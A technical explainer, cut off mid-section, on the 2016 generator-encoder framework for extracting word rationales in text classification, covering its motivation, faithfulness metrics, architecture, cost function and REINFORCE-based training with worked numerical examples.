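# The generator-encoder framework for extracting rationales in text classification

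## What problem was the framework built to solve?

The generator-encoder framework is a way to build text-prediction models that show which words each prediction was based on. One neural network, the generator, selects a few words from the text. A second, the encoder, receives only those words and predicts a label or a rating. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced the design at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016). They called the selected words a rationale, and they trained both networks without annotations marking which words to select.

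### Predictions without reasons

Text classification means assigning a label to a piece of text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. A neural classifier first replaces each word with a vector, a list of numbers that represents the word. A recurrent network then goes through the text in order and keeps a running vector called its state. At each word, it computes a new state from that word's vector and the previous state: $h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$. After the last word, another formula turns the state into a prediction. All these formulas contain parameters, adjustable numbers that start out more or less random. A loss function measures how far a prediction is from the correct answer, for example by taking the squared difference. Training uses gradient descent, which shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. After enough rounds over enough labelled texts,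 the classifier's predictions become accurate.

Neural text classifiers make predictions without giving reasons for them. The network that Lei and colleagues chose for predicting beer ratings has about 323,000 parameters, and reading them all would not show which phrase of a review lowered the rating. Lei (2017), in *Interpretable Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, explains that the word vectors pass through a series of non-linear transformations, which leaves no simple way to trace a prediction back to the words. The 2016 paper gives medicine as the case where this matters most, because a prediction there may decide a treatment and somebody has to be able to check what it is based on.

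A classifier can also be accurate while relying on irrelevant words. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined an older, non-neural classifier that separated newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It correctly classified 94% of messages outside its training data, but it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The test messages came from the same collection and had the same pattern, so measuring accuracy on them didn't reveal the problem.

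### What counts as a rationale

Lei and colleagues define a rationale as a subset of the input's words that meets two requirements. The words must form short, coherent pieces of text, such as phrases. They must also be sufficient, meaning that the encoder should reach nearly the same prediction from them alone as from the full text. If gen(x) is the set of words selected from a text x, and enc is the encoder, then enc(gen(x)) should be close to enc(x). The two requirements conflict because the full text is always sufficient but never short.

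Users want a rationale that a person can interpret, but interpretability is harder to measure than length, so the framework requires the rationale to be short. The paper openly assumes that a short selection of words is interpretable. This assumption is convenient because a program can count words, but it can fail, as a small example shows.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), a follow-up co-written by Jaakkola, reprints a very short beer review labelled negative for appearance. The reviewer calls the beer "really cloudy", with "lots of sediment" and a washed-out yellow colour, compares it to "swamp water", says it looks "pretty gross", and notes that it has no head and no lacing (the foam that clings to the glass). The 2016 design selected "really cloudy lots", "yellow", "no" and "no". This selection is short, but its coherence is questionable, and most people would have underlined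 "pretty gross" instead.

Both selections are extractive, meaning that every word in them comes from the review. A freely written (or abstractive) explanation would be a new sentence, such as "The reviewer disliked the look of the beer because it was murky and flat." Free text reads better and can bring in knowledge from outside the input. It can also explain how several words combine, which a set of highlighted words cannot do. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes that recent research has drifted toward free text and written-out reasoning steps. But Sun also notes an advantage of extracts that is directly relevant to the 2016 design. A researcher can delete the highlighted words from the input, run the model again and see what changes. This test doesn't work for a freely written explanation, because the explanation was never part of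 the input.

### Plausible, faithful, or both

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's "plausibility", which is how convincing it is to people, from its "faithfulness", which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. An explanation can have one without the other. For example, a classifier might have learned only that negative reviews contain the word "no" more often. It would label the swamp-water review correctly, but highlighting "pretty gross" as the explanation would be plausible and unfaithful, because the classifier relied on the two occurrences of "no". Highlighting those would be faithful but unconvincing.

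Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They conclude that people's opinions of an explanation can't be evidence of its faithfulness, because anyone who already knew how the model reasoned wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with words that annotators marked doesn't test faithfulness either, because it measures agreement with people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the deliberate pursuit of plausibility as an ethical problem, since a plausible explanation persuades people whether or not the model is right.

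Most attempts to test the faithfulness of extracts rely on two properties, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Lei and colleagues' definition includes sufficiency but not comprehensiveness. The 2019 follow-up added comprehensiveness, which requires that little evidence for the prediction remain once the selected words are removed. In the swamp-water review, "really cloudy lots", "yellow", "no" and "no" may well be sufficient for a negative label, but they are not comprehensive, because the remaining text still contains "pretty gross" and "swamp water", which indicate the label just as clearly.

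DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of test datasets for rationales, turned both properties into subtractions. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that a model gives to its predicted label on the full text, $m(r)$ the probability it gives to that label on the rationale alone, and $m(x \setminus r)$ the probability on the text with the rationale removed. Then

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r).$$

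Suppose a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 on the whole review, 0.85 on the rationale alone, and 0.40 on the review without the rationale. Sufficiency is 0.05 (0.90 − 0.85), and a low value is good because it means the model does almost as well with the rationale alone as with the full text. Comprehensiveness is 0.50 (0.90 − 0.40), and a high value is good because it means that removing the rationale greatly reduces the model's confidence.

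The 2019 follow-up and ERASER define sufficiency and comprehensiveness slightly differently. The follow-up defines them by how much the words reveal about the true label, while ERASER measures how one particular model responds to the words. A model that had never learned what "gross" means would lose its confidence once "cloudy" and "no" were removed, so the rationale would score well on ERASER's comprehensiveness, even though any reader could still tell the label from the remaining words.

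Neither version establishes whether a rationale is faithful. Removing words from a text produces an input unlike the model's training data, so the output may change as much because the input is unusual as because evidence is missing. Sun (2026) recommends treating such scores as specific diagnostic tests and still considers measuring faithfulness an open problem.

### What existed in 2016

The term "rationale" is nine years older than the framework. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, used it for phrases that a person highlights as evidence for a label. One of the three researchers marked an average of between eight and nine phrases in each of 1,800 film reviews. They then made copies of every review, each with one marked phrase deleted, and required the classifier to be more confident about the original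 than about each copy by a set margin. Accuracy on held-out reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%.

The drawback was the extra human time. In a separate timing study, three of four annotators took roughly twice as long to mark phrases as well as labels as they did to label alone, and the fourth took more than four times as long. Lei and colleagues had a more basic objection. Zaidan and colleagues used rationales as input to get better labels, but their classifier did not produce a rationale for a new review, and producing one was the goal of the 2016 paper.

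In a side result from 2007, a classifier trained only on the marked phrases did worse than one trained on the reviews with those phrases removed. Both classifiers were tested on complete reviews, so this was not a clean test of whether the marked phrases are sufficient for classification, and both used only the presence or absence of single words. Still, the result is an early sign that the words people mark differ from the words a classifier can learn from.

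By 2016, many neural networks included attention, which seemed to provide reasons for their outputs without extra work. *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba et al., 2015) describes its two main forms in a system that captions images. For each word of the caption, the network computes a positive weight for every region of the image, and the weights add up to one. Soft attention multiplies each region's vector by its weight and passes on the sum. Stochastic or "hard" attention uses the weights as probabilities to draw one region at random, and passes on only that region's vector. In text, the weights apply to words instead of regions, and a user can treat the heavily weighted words as a kind of explanation.

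With soft attention, though, even a word with a weight of 0.01 contributes to the prediction, so nobody can say that the prediction rested only on the top few words. In a recurrent network, the vector at each position also carries information from neighbouring words, so a weight on that position is hard to interpret as a weight on the word. DeYoung and colleagues give this mixing as the likely reason for later findings that attention weights often fail as faithful explanations. Those findings date from 2019 onward, and Lei and colleagues did not base their argument on them. They described their method as a type of stochastic attention with a different architecture and objective. They wanted to add a clean separation between selecting and predicting, so that a designer could directly control what kind of rationale the model may produce.

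The third option was to leave the trained model alone and explain it from outside. LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used to expose the newsgroup classifier, works on one prediction at a time:

1. It makes many altered copies of the text, each with some words removed at random.
2. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the outputs.
3. It fits a simple linear formula to those outputs, with more weight on copies close to the original and with a cap on the number of words in the formula.

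The words with the largest coefficients in LIME's linear formula are the explanation. LIME works with any classifier, an advantage the 2016 design lacks. But the formula only approximates the classifier around a single text, and Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the classifier behaves very irregularly even near that text. Lei and colleagues contrasted their method with LIME in what an explanation is and where it comes from. LIME's words are the important terms in an approximation, and the classifier may not reach the same prediction from those words alone. LIME also selects the words after training, so the selection has no influence on how the classifier works. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, call such methods post-hoc and contrast them with joint methods, which train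 the model and its explanation together.

### The proposal and its names

The 2016 method makes word selection a step within the predictor and learns both jointly, using only the labels the predictor would need anyway. During training, the generator selects words and the encoder predicts from them. Both networks are trained on a single loss that combines the prediction error with penalties for each selected word and for breaking the selection into scattered pieces. The generator becomes more likely to make selections that lead to good predictions from few words. Lei and colleagues call the task "entirely unsupervised" because no one marks rationales, but the texts still need labels or ratings. The encoder has no access to words outside the rationale, a guarantee that neither soft attention nor LIME provides, although the generator still receives the whole text.

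The name "encoder" confuses newcomers because this part makes the prediction. Lei and colleagues chose it because the network maps a text to a vector of target values. In their review task, each number in that vector is a rating. In their other task, finding similar questions on a help forum for the Ubuntu operating system, the vector has no meaning by itself and is used only to compare questions. Later authors who worked on classification used plainer names. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) has a "generator" and a "classifier", while *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* has a "generator" or "selector" and a "predictor". DeYoung and colleagues reversed the original usage in ERASER, where the "encoder" extracts the words and a "decoder" predicts. Papers that use the 2016 design as a baseline usually call it RNP, after the title *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*.

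The beer review task was originally regression and was only later turned into text classification. Reviewers gave the beers between 0 and 5 stars, with fractions allowed, and Lei and colleagues rescaled those ratings to run from 0 to 1 and trained the model to predict the number. Later work split the ratings into two classes. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), for instance, cut the appearance ratings at 0.6 to get positive and negative classes of about equal size. The paper suggests that regression typically gives the generator more feedback than a two-way label does, which makes the two networks less likely to end up using a private code instead of a readable rationale.

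## How do the generator and encoder process a review?

Suppose a beer review consists of five words, "gorgeous amber colour, smells stale", and a trained model has to predict the appearance rating. The generator first computes a selection probability for every word. A random draw then turns these probabilities into a mask, a string of zeros and ones with one digit per word. The encoder reads the words marked 1 and outputs a number between 0 and 1. With the mask 11100, the encoder would receive "gorgeous amber colour", and an output of 0.9 would correspond to 4.5 stars out of 5.

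### From words to selection probabilities

Whether a word is worth selecting depends on the words around it. "Amber" can describe the colour of a beer, but in "amber ale" it names a style, and the word that settles the matter comes afterwards. For this reason Lei and colleagues gave the generator two recurrent networks, one running from the first word to the last and the other from the last word to the first:

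$$\overrightarrow{h_t} = \overrightarrow{f}(x_t, \overrightarrow{h_{t-1}}), \qquad \overleftarrow{h_t} = \overleftarrow{f}(x_t, \overleftarrow{h_{t+1}}).$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector for word number $t$. The forward state $\overrightarrow{h_t}$ carries information from the start of the review up to that word, and the backward state $\overleftarrow{h_t}$ carries information from the end of the review back to it. In the beer experiments each state had 200 numbers, so 400 numbers together represent a word in its full context. The generator converts them into a probability:

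$$p(z_t = 1 \mid x) = \sigma\left(W^z[\overrightarrow{h_t}; \overleftarrow{h_t}] + b^z\right).$$

The digit $z_t$ is 1 if the mask selects the word and 0 if it doesn't. $W^z$ is a set of learned weights and $b^z$ a learned constant, so the expression in brackets is a weighted sum. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, converts that sum to a probability between 0 and 1. For example, a sum of 0 gives 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives about 0.88.

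### Independent selection

The simpler of the two generators in the 2016 paper makes a separate random draw for each word. The probability of a whole mask is then a product:

$$p(z \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{l} p(z_t \mid x),$$

where $l$ is the number of words. A selected word contributes its selection probability to the product, and an unselected word contributes one minus that probability. For the mask 11100, the calculation might look like this:

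| Word | Selection probability | Digit | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| gorgeous | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| amber | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| colour | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| smells | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| stale | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

Multiplying the factors gives a probability of 0.311 for the mask 11100. This is the most probable of the 32 possible masks for five words, but the generator draws it less than a third of the time. The next most probable mask is 11000, which omits "colour" and has a probability of 0.207. The other thirty masks share the remaining 48%.

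Only the draws are independent. Once the generator has computed the five probabilities, the outcome for "amber" has no effect on the outcome for "colour". The probability for "amber" still depends on every word of the review, because the forward and backward states carry the context.

### Dependent selection

Drawing each word independently is a drawback when the generator is uncertain about a phrase. Suppose it gives "amber" and "colour" a probability of 0.5 each. Independent draws are equally likely to select both words, neither word, only "amber" or only "colour", so half of all masks split the phrase. A better generator would usually select or omit the phrase as a whole. If "colour" had a probability of 0.9 when "amber" was selected and 0.1 when it was not, each word would still have an overall probability of 0.5, but only one mask in ten would split the phrase.

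The dependent generator makes this possible by conditioning every draw on the earlier ones:

$$p(z \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{l} p(z_t \mid x, z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1}).$$

An additional recurrent layer keeps track of the earlier choices in a state $s_t$:

$$p(z_t = 1 \mid x, z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1}) = \sigma\left(W^z[\overrightarrow{h_t}; \overleftarrow{h_t}; s_{t-1}] + b^z\right),$$
$$s_t = f_z\left([\overrightarrow{h_t}; \overleftarrow{h_t}; z_t], s_{t-1}\right).$$

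The model now has to draw the mask from left to right. After it draws the digit for "amber", it updates $s_t$ with that digit and uses the new state to compute the probability for "colour". Lei and colleagues gave the layer that computes $s_t$ 30 states to keep the two generators similar in size, with about 358,000 parameters in the dependent version and about 323,000 in the independent one.

The independent generator can select phrases and avoid selecting a word that it has selected elsewhere in the text, so the 2016 paper's claim that it can do neither is slightly too strong. If it gives three neighbouring words a probability of 0.99 each, it will select the whole phrase 97% of the time. It can also give the first "gorgeous" in a review a probability near 1 and the second a probability near 0. However, it cannot favour selecting exactly one of the two without favouring a particular one.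 The difference between the generators therefore matters most while the probabilities are far from 0 and 1, as they may be early in training.

Lei and colleagues consider independent selection "often sufficient", and many later versions use only that. *text_nn*, a reimplementation in PyTorch, omits the dependent generator. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) describes the standard design as making a separate draw for each word. But Bastings, Aziz and Titov kept the extra recurrent layer when they repeated the beer experiment with a new kind of mask in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019).

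### The encoder and the missing words

The encoder is a separate network with its own parameters, and it receives none of the generator's internal states. It starts again from the vectors of the selected words. If $h_l$ is its state after the last input, the prediction is

$$h_t = f_e(x_t, h_{t-1}), \qquad \tilde{y} = \sigma(W^e h_l + b^e).$$

The sigmoid keeps the predicted rating $\tilde{y}$ between 0 and 1. Lei and colleagues stacked two recurrent layers of 200 states, so the lower layer's states are the input to the upper layer.

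In reading notes on the 2016 paper, Alexandre Allauzen suspects that predicting from the final state alone could favour words near the end of a text. The notes contain no experiment to support this, but recurrent networks tend to lose early information over long inputs. Bastings and colleagues' encoder is less prone to this because it reads the rationale in both directions and combines the two final states.

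A program can withhold unselected words by dropping them, which gives the encoder a shorter text, or by replacing their vectors with zeros, which keeps the other words in their original positions. The 2016 paper defines the rationale as the set of words whose digit is 1 and describes the generator's output as a shorter sequence, which suggests dropping. Bastings and colleagues multiply each word vector by its digit, which leaves selected words unchanged and turns unselected ones into zeros. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* and *Breaking Free from MMI* also define the rationale by multiplication.

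Whether the unselected words are dropped or zeroed makes a small difference to the prediction. With the mask 10100, dropping turns the review into "gorgeous colour", while zeroing keeps an empty position between the two words. A recurrent network still updates its state at an empty position, using its previous state and its learned constants. With zeroing, the encoder's output can therefore depend on how far apart the selected words were and how many words followed them. With either method, the output cannot depend on what the missing words were.

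### The recurrent convolution unit

The functions written as $f$ in the formulas above can be any recurrent unit. Lei and colleagues used one from their own earlier work, the recurrent convolution (RCNN). An ordinary convolution for text computes features from short runs of neighbouring words, for instance from every adjacent pair. In "not that good", the important pair is "not" and "good", which are not adjacent. Lei points out that an ordinary convolutional network needs several layers to connect such words. The RCNN includes pairs with gaps between them from the start, and a gate controls how quickly the influence of earlier words fades:

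$$\lambda_t = \sigma(W^\lambda x_t + U^\lambda h_{t-1} + b^\lambda).$$

The gate $\lambda_t$ has one value between 0 and 1 for each of the 200 states, and it depends on the current word and on the previous state. (The paper also uses the letter λ for two penalty weights in the training cost, which have nothing to do with the gate.) The gate enters two running averages:

$$c^{(1)}_t = \lambda_t \odot c^{(1)}_{t-1} + (1-\lambda_t) \odot (W_1 x_t),$$
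$$c^{(2)}_t = \lambda_t \odot c^{(2)}_{t-1} + (1-\lambda_t) \odot (c^{(1)}_{t-1} + W_2 x_t),$$
$$h_t = \tanh(c^{(2)}_t + b).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors element by element. The average $c^{(1)}$ collects features of single words, and $c^{(2)}$ collects features of word pairs by combining the current word with the average of the earlier ones. The tanh function then maps every number to a value between −1 and 1.

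Suppose the gate stays at 0.5 throughout "not that good". When the unit reaches "good", $c^{(1)}$ contains "that" with a weight of 0.5 and "not" with a weight of 0.25. The pair "not … good" therefore enters the calculation, with half the weight that the earlier word gets in "that good". If the gate were 0, the unit would forget everything except the previous word. In that case, as Lei (2017), in *Interpretable Neural Models for NLP*, a set of slides, shows, the formulas reduce to an ordinary one-layer convolution:

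$$h_t = \tanh(W_1 x_{t-1} + W_2 x_t),$$

leaving out the constant $b$. A gate near 1 has the opposite effect, because the averages then barely change when a new word arrives.

The RCNN's main advantage over the more common long short-term memory unit (LSTM) is that it is smaller, with four weight matrices instead of eight. With two layers of 200 states, the LSTM encoder in the 2016 paper has 644,000 parameters, about twice as many as the RCNN encoder. Lei and colleagues measured a mean squared error of 0.0087 with the RCNN and 0.0094 with the LSTM on the full reviews. Bastings and colleagues repeated the comparison with bidirectional networks, and the gap almost disappeared, at 0.0088 against 0.0089.

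The generator-encoder framework does not require this unit. Lei and colleagues suggest that the encoder could also be a convolutional network, an average of word vectors passed through further layers, or even a non-neural boosting classifier. Their only condition for the generator is that masks can be sampled from it efficiently. Lei's slides describe a version in which both networks are convolutional, used for hospital pathology reports that often exceed 1,000 words but follow a fixed structure. DeYoung and colleagues built theirs around either BERT, a large pretrained language network, or pretrained GloVe word vectors. Kane, Neeb and Shaw, in *Rationalizing Sentiment Analysis in Tensorflow*, got better results from plain recurrent units than from LSTMs, although they did not have time to tune any of their models.

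### Choosing a mask after training

During training, random draws let the generator try different selections. A user of the finished model, however, presumably wants the same rationale every time they submit the same review. With the probabilities in the table above, random draws would give a mask other than 11100 in 69% of cases, and the predicted rating could change with the mask. The 2016 paper does not specify how the model should choose a mask after training. Allauzen raises the same question in his notes and suggests a threshold of 0.5.

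When words are selected independently, such a threshold gives the most probable mask overall, because choosing the more probable digit for each word makes every factor of the product as large as possible. In the example, that mask is 11100. Bastings and colleagues use a similar rule in their model. They take the most likely outcome for each word, but their masks can also contain values between 0 and 1.

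With dependent selection, choosing the more probable digit at each step can miss the most probable mask. For example, suppose the first word of a two-word text has a selection probability of 0.6, and the second has a probability of 0.5 if the first is selected and 0.1 if it isn't. Choosing from left to right selects the first word and produces a mask with a probability of 0.30, whichever digit comes second, but the mask 00 has a probability of 0.36 (0.4 × 0.9). Finding the most probable mask for a long review would require searching many combinations.

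Another option is to fix how much text is selected. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) ranks the parts of a text by the generator's scores and keeps a preset percentage. At 40%, the five-word review would keep "gorgeous" and "amber" and lose "colour", even though "colour" has a probability above 0.5. This makes models easy to compare at equal length, but it selects the same share of words from a review that discusses appearance at length as from one that barely mentions it.

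### What the encoder cannot use

An unselected word does not enter the encoder, whichever rule produces the mask. Yu and colleagues call this guarantee "certification of exclusion" and consider it the particular advantage of selection over attention. For example, if "wonderful" replaces "stale" while the mask stays at 11100, the encoder's input is exactly the same, so the predicted rating must be the same too.

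Unselected words are guaranteed not to affect the prediction only if each word's digit is exactly 0 or 1. Kane and colleagues had trouble training the model with randomly drawn digits, so they replaced the draws with a steep sigmoid, $z = \sigma(60(p - 0.5))$, where $p$ is the word's selection probability. At a probability of 0.4, the word's weight is only 0.002, so the word is nearly excluded. At 0.48 the weight is 0.23, so a word below the 0.5 threshold would still contribute noticeably to the prediction.

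Setting a word to exactly zero excludes it only from the encoder's input. The generator reads the whole review, including "stale", before it computes any of the five probabilities. If the reviewer had written "wonderful" instead of "stale", the backward states for all the earlier words would change, and the model might select "gorgeous amber" without "colour". An unselected word can therefore affect the rating by changing which other words are selected, which limits how much the rationale explains.

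## How are the two networks trained together?

Because no one marks words in the training reviews, the generator has to learn from the encoder's results whether "gorgeous amber colour" was a good selection. Lei and colleagues give each mask a single score, called the cost, and adjust both networks to lower the average cost of the masks the generator draws.

### The cost of a mask

For a review $x$ with the true rating $y$, the cost of a mask $z$ is

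$$\text{cost}(z,x,y) = \left(\text{enc}(z,x) - y\right)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|.$$

The first term is the squared prediction error, summed over aspects if the model predicts several at once. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds $\lambda_1$ for every selected word. The third is the contiguity penalty, which adds $\lambda_2$ for every switch between selected and unselected words. Lei's slides label the three terms sufficiency, sparsity and coherency.

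The first term differs slightly from the 2016 paper's definition of sufficiency because it compares the prediction with the true rating rather than with the prediction from the full text. Joint training never requires the encoder to read the full text.

Training searches for the encoder parameters $\theta_e$ and generator parameters $\theta_g$ that minimise the expected cost over the training set $D$:

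$$\min_{\theta_e,\theta_g} \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \mathbb{E}_{z\sim \text{gen}(x)}\left[\text{cost}(z,x,y)\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over all possible masks, with each mask weighted by its probability.

All three terms are necessary. Without the prediction error, the best mask would be empty, since selecting no words incurs no penalty. Without the sparsity penalty, the generator could select the whole review, since this gives the encoder all the evidence and incurs no contiguity penalty. Bastings and colleagues point out that the model would then be an ordinary text classifier. Without the contiguity penalty, twenty words scattered across a review would incur the same penalty as two ten-word phrases, and the rationale could be hard to read.

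### What the penalties amount to

For the beer aspects, Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 0.0002, 0.0003 or 0.0004, and $\lambda_2$ to twice that value. The average review has 145 words. With $\lambda_1 = 0.0003$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.0006$, the penalties for such a review are as follows:

| Selection | Words | Switches | Sparsity penalty | Contiguity penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
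| Two interior spans | 20 | 4 | 0.0060 | 0.0024 | 0.0084 |
| Isolated interior words | 20 | 40 | 0.0060 | 0.0240 | 0.0300 |
| Whole review | 145 | 0 | 0.0435 | 0 | 0.0435 |

"Interior" means that a span touches neither end of the review, so that it has a switch on each side.

The encoder's mean squared error on full reviews was about 0.009, a typical miss of just under half a star. Selecting twenty words in two spans gives a penalty about equal to this error. Scattering the same words adds another 0.0216, more than twice the error, and selecting the whole review gives a penalty almost five times the error. With these weights, the penalties strongly influence the choice of rationale even when the candidates differ in prediction error.

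The comparison is rough because the 0.009 error comes from a model trained on general reviews. For the rationale experiments, Lei and colleagues used de-correlated subsets, in which the ratings of the other aspects poorly predict the target rating. Lei's thesis plots the total cost for smell on a scale from about 0.03 to 0.06. Selecting ten words in two spans would add only 0.0054 to that cost, so the prediction errors on the smell subset were probably well above 0.009.

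The weights also determine which words are worth adding. Extending a span by one word adds 0.0003 to the penalty, while selecting an isolated word adds 0.0015 because it creates two switches. Filling a gap of $k$ words between two spans adds $k\lambda_1$ but removes two switches, which subtracts $2\lambda_2$, or $4\lambda_1$ here. Filling a gap of up to three words therefore lowers the loss as long as the prediction stays the same. As a result, a rationale can contain words that contribute nothing to the prediction and are selected only because they join two useful ones.

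How much a word has to improve the prediction to be worth selecting depends on how far off the prediction already is. If it is off by 0.1, or half a star, the squared error is 0.01. Extending a span by one word is then worthwhile if the error falls below 0.0985, an improvement of less than a hundredth of a star. If the prediction is off by only 0.02, the squared error is 0.0004, and the extra word would have to remove three quarters of it.

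The sparsity penalty is proportional to the number of selected words, so selecting 14% of a 290-word review incurs twice the penalty of selecting 14% of a 145-word one. Fixed weights therefore favour selecting a smaller share of longer reviews. *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead penalises the distance between the average share of selected words and a preset target. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* penalises only the words selected beyond a set number.

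Penalty weights are also meaningful only relative to the loss they accompany. For question retrieval, Lei and colleagues replaced the squared error with a hinge loss, which compares how close a question is to similar and to unrelated questions. They tried values of $\lambda_1$ from 0.008 to 0.015 for this task, at least twenty times the largest value for beer reviews, and also tried setting $\lambda_2$ to zero.

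### Why the average needs sampling

Calculating the expected cost exactly would require running the encoder on every possible mask. A text of $l$ words has $2^l$ masks, or about $4.5 \times 10^{43}$ for a 145-word review. Lei and colleagues note that stronger assumptions about the two networks might make the exact calculation feasible, but they assume only that masks are easy to sample.

With independent selection, the prediction error is the only part that requires this huge sum. If $p_t$ is the selection probability of word $t$, the expected number of selected words is simply the sum of the $p_t$. The expected number of switches is also easy to calculate:

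$$\sum_t \left[p_t(1-p_{t-1}) + (1-p_t)p_{t-1}\right].$$

Bastings and colleagues use formulas of this kind for their masks. The 2016 method instead computes both penalties, along with the prediction error, on the sampled masks. The penalties therefore add sampling noise that could be avoided if words were selected independently.

Sampling also makes the generator harder to train. Gradient descent relies on how the loss changes when a parameter changes slightly. But a drawn digit is either 0 or 1, and a slight change in its probability usually doesn't change it. Ordinary backpropagation, which traces the error back through the network step by step, can therefore adjust the encoder but cannot pass through the mask to the generator.

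### The two gradients

The way around this is to differentiate the probabilities of the masks instead of the masks themselves. For a single review, the gradient of the expected cost with respect to the generator's parameters is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_g}\sum_z p(z|x)\,\text{cost}(z,x,y) = \sum_z \text{cost}(z,x,y)\,\frac{\partial p(z|x)}{\partial\theta_g}.$$

The cost stays outside the derivative because, for a fixed mask, it does not depend on the generator. The derivative of a logarithm gives

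$$\frac{\partial p(z|x)}{\partial\theta_g} = p(z|x)\,\frac{\partial \log p(z|x)}{\partial\theta_g}.$$

Substituting this turns the sum back into an average over masks:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{gen}(x)}\left[\text{cost}(z,x,y)\,\frac{\partial\log p(z|x)}{\partial\theta_g}\right].$$

A program can estimate such an average by drawing a few masks from the generator, computing the expression in brackets for each, and averaging the results. This is the REINFORCE method, which Ronald Williams published in 1992 for reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards for its actions in different situations. Here the review is the situation, the mask is the action, and a low cost corresponds to a high reward.

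With independent selection, the derivative has a simple form. Let $a_t$ be the logit of word $t$, the weighted sum that the sigmoid turns into the probability $p_t$. If the generator selects the word, the derivative of $\log p_t$ with respect to $a_t$ is $1 - p_t$. If it doesn't, the derivative of $\log(1-p_t)$ is $-p_t$. Both cases fit one formula:

$$\frac{\partial\log p(z|x)}{\partial a_t} = z_t - p_t.$$

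Each sampled gradient is therefore the cost multiplied by $z_t - p_t$. Backpropagation then carries it from the logits to the generator's other parameters.

The encoder's gradient is simpler, because the encoder has no influence on the probabilities of the masks:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_e}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{gen}(x)}\left[\text{cost}(z,x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{gen}(x)}\left[\frac{\partial\,\text{cost}(z,x,y)}{\partial\theta_e}\right].$$

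The penalties do not depend on the encoder's parameters either, so only the prediction error contributes to the encoder's gradient. For each sampled mask, this is the ordinary gradient for a network that predicts a rating from a short text.

One round of training then goes as follows:

1. The program picks a few reviews at random, and the generator computes selection probabilities for their words.
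2. It draws one or more masks for each review.
3. The encoder predicts a rating from each set of selected words.
4. The program adds the penalties to each squared error to get the cost of each mask.
5. It updates the encoder by backpropagation and the generator by REINFORCE.

Lei and colleagues call the gradient "doubly stochastic" because chance enters twice, in the choice of reviews and in the choice of masks.

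The generator thus learns which masks work for the current encoder. If the encoder has not yet learned that "gorgeous" goes with high ratings, selecting the word brings little benefit. The encoder can only learn about words that the generator selects at least occasionally.

### A two-word example

The estimator is easy to check on a text of two words, "gorgeous bottle", with a selection probability of 0.5 for each word. Suppose that selecting "gorgeous" lowers the cost by 0.20, because the encoder can then predict the appearance rating, and that selecting "bottle" adds 0.01 to the cost. All four masks are equally likely:

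| Mask | Cost | Sampled gradient for "gorgeous" | Sampled gradient for "bottle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 0.05 | +0.025 | −0.025 |
| (1,1) | 0.06 | +0.030 | +0.030 |
| (0,0) | 0.25 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| (0,1) | 0.26 | −0.130 | +0.130 |
| Average | 0.155 | −0.050 | +0.0025 |

Gradient descent moves each logit opposite to its gradient, so on average the generator becomes more likely to select "gorgeous" and slightly less likely to select "bottle", as it should.

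There are only four masks, so these averages can be checked without sampling. The expected cost is $0.25 - 0.20p_1 + 0.01p_2$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two selection probabilities. At a probability of 0.5, a small change in a logit changes the probability by a quarter as much. The exact gradients with respect to the logits are therefore −0.20/4 = −0.05 and 0.01/4 = 0.0025.

Single draws are much less reliable. For "bottle", they range from −0.125 to +0.13, even though the true value is 0.0025. Their standard deviation is about 0.092, or 37 times the true gradient. Averaging about 1,360 draws would reduce the standard error to the size of the true gradient. The estimates vary this much because each one attributes the whole cost to the choice about "bottle", while that cost mostly depends on whether the generator also selected "gorgeous".

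Even for "gorgeous", half of the draws produce an update that makes the generator less likely to select the word. Because every cost is positive, each update lowers the probability of the mask just drawn, even if it was a good one. The generator still learns to select "gorgeous" because masks without it have higher costs and produce larger updates.

### Reducing the noise

Subtracting a fixed number $b$, called a baseline, from every cost makes the estimates less noisy. It leaves the average gradient unchanged because the probabilities of all masks always add up to one:

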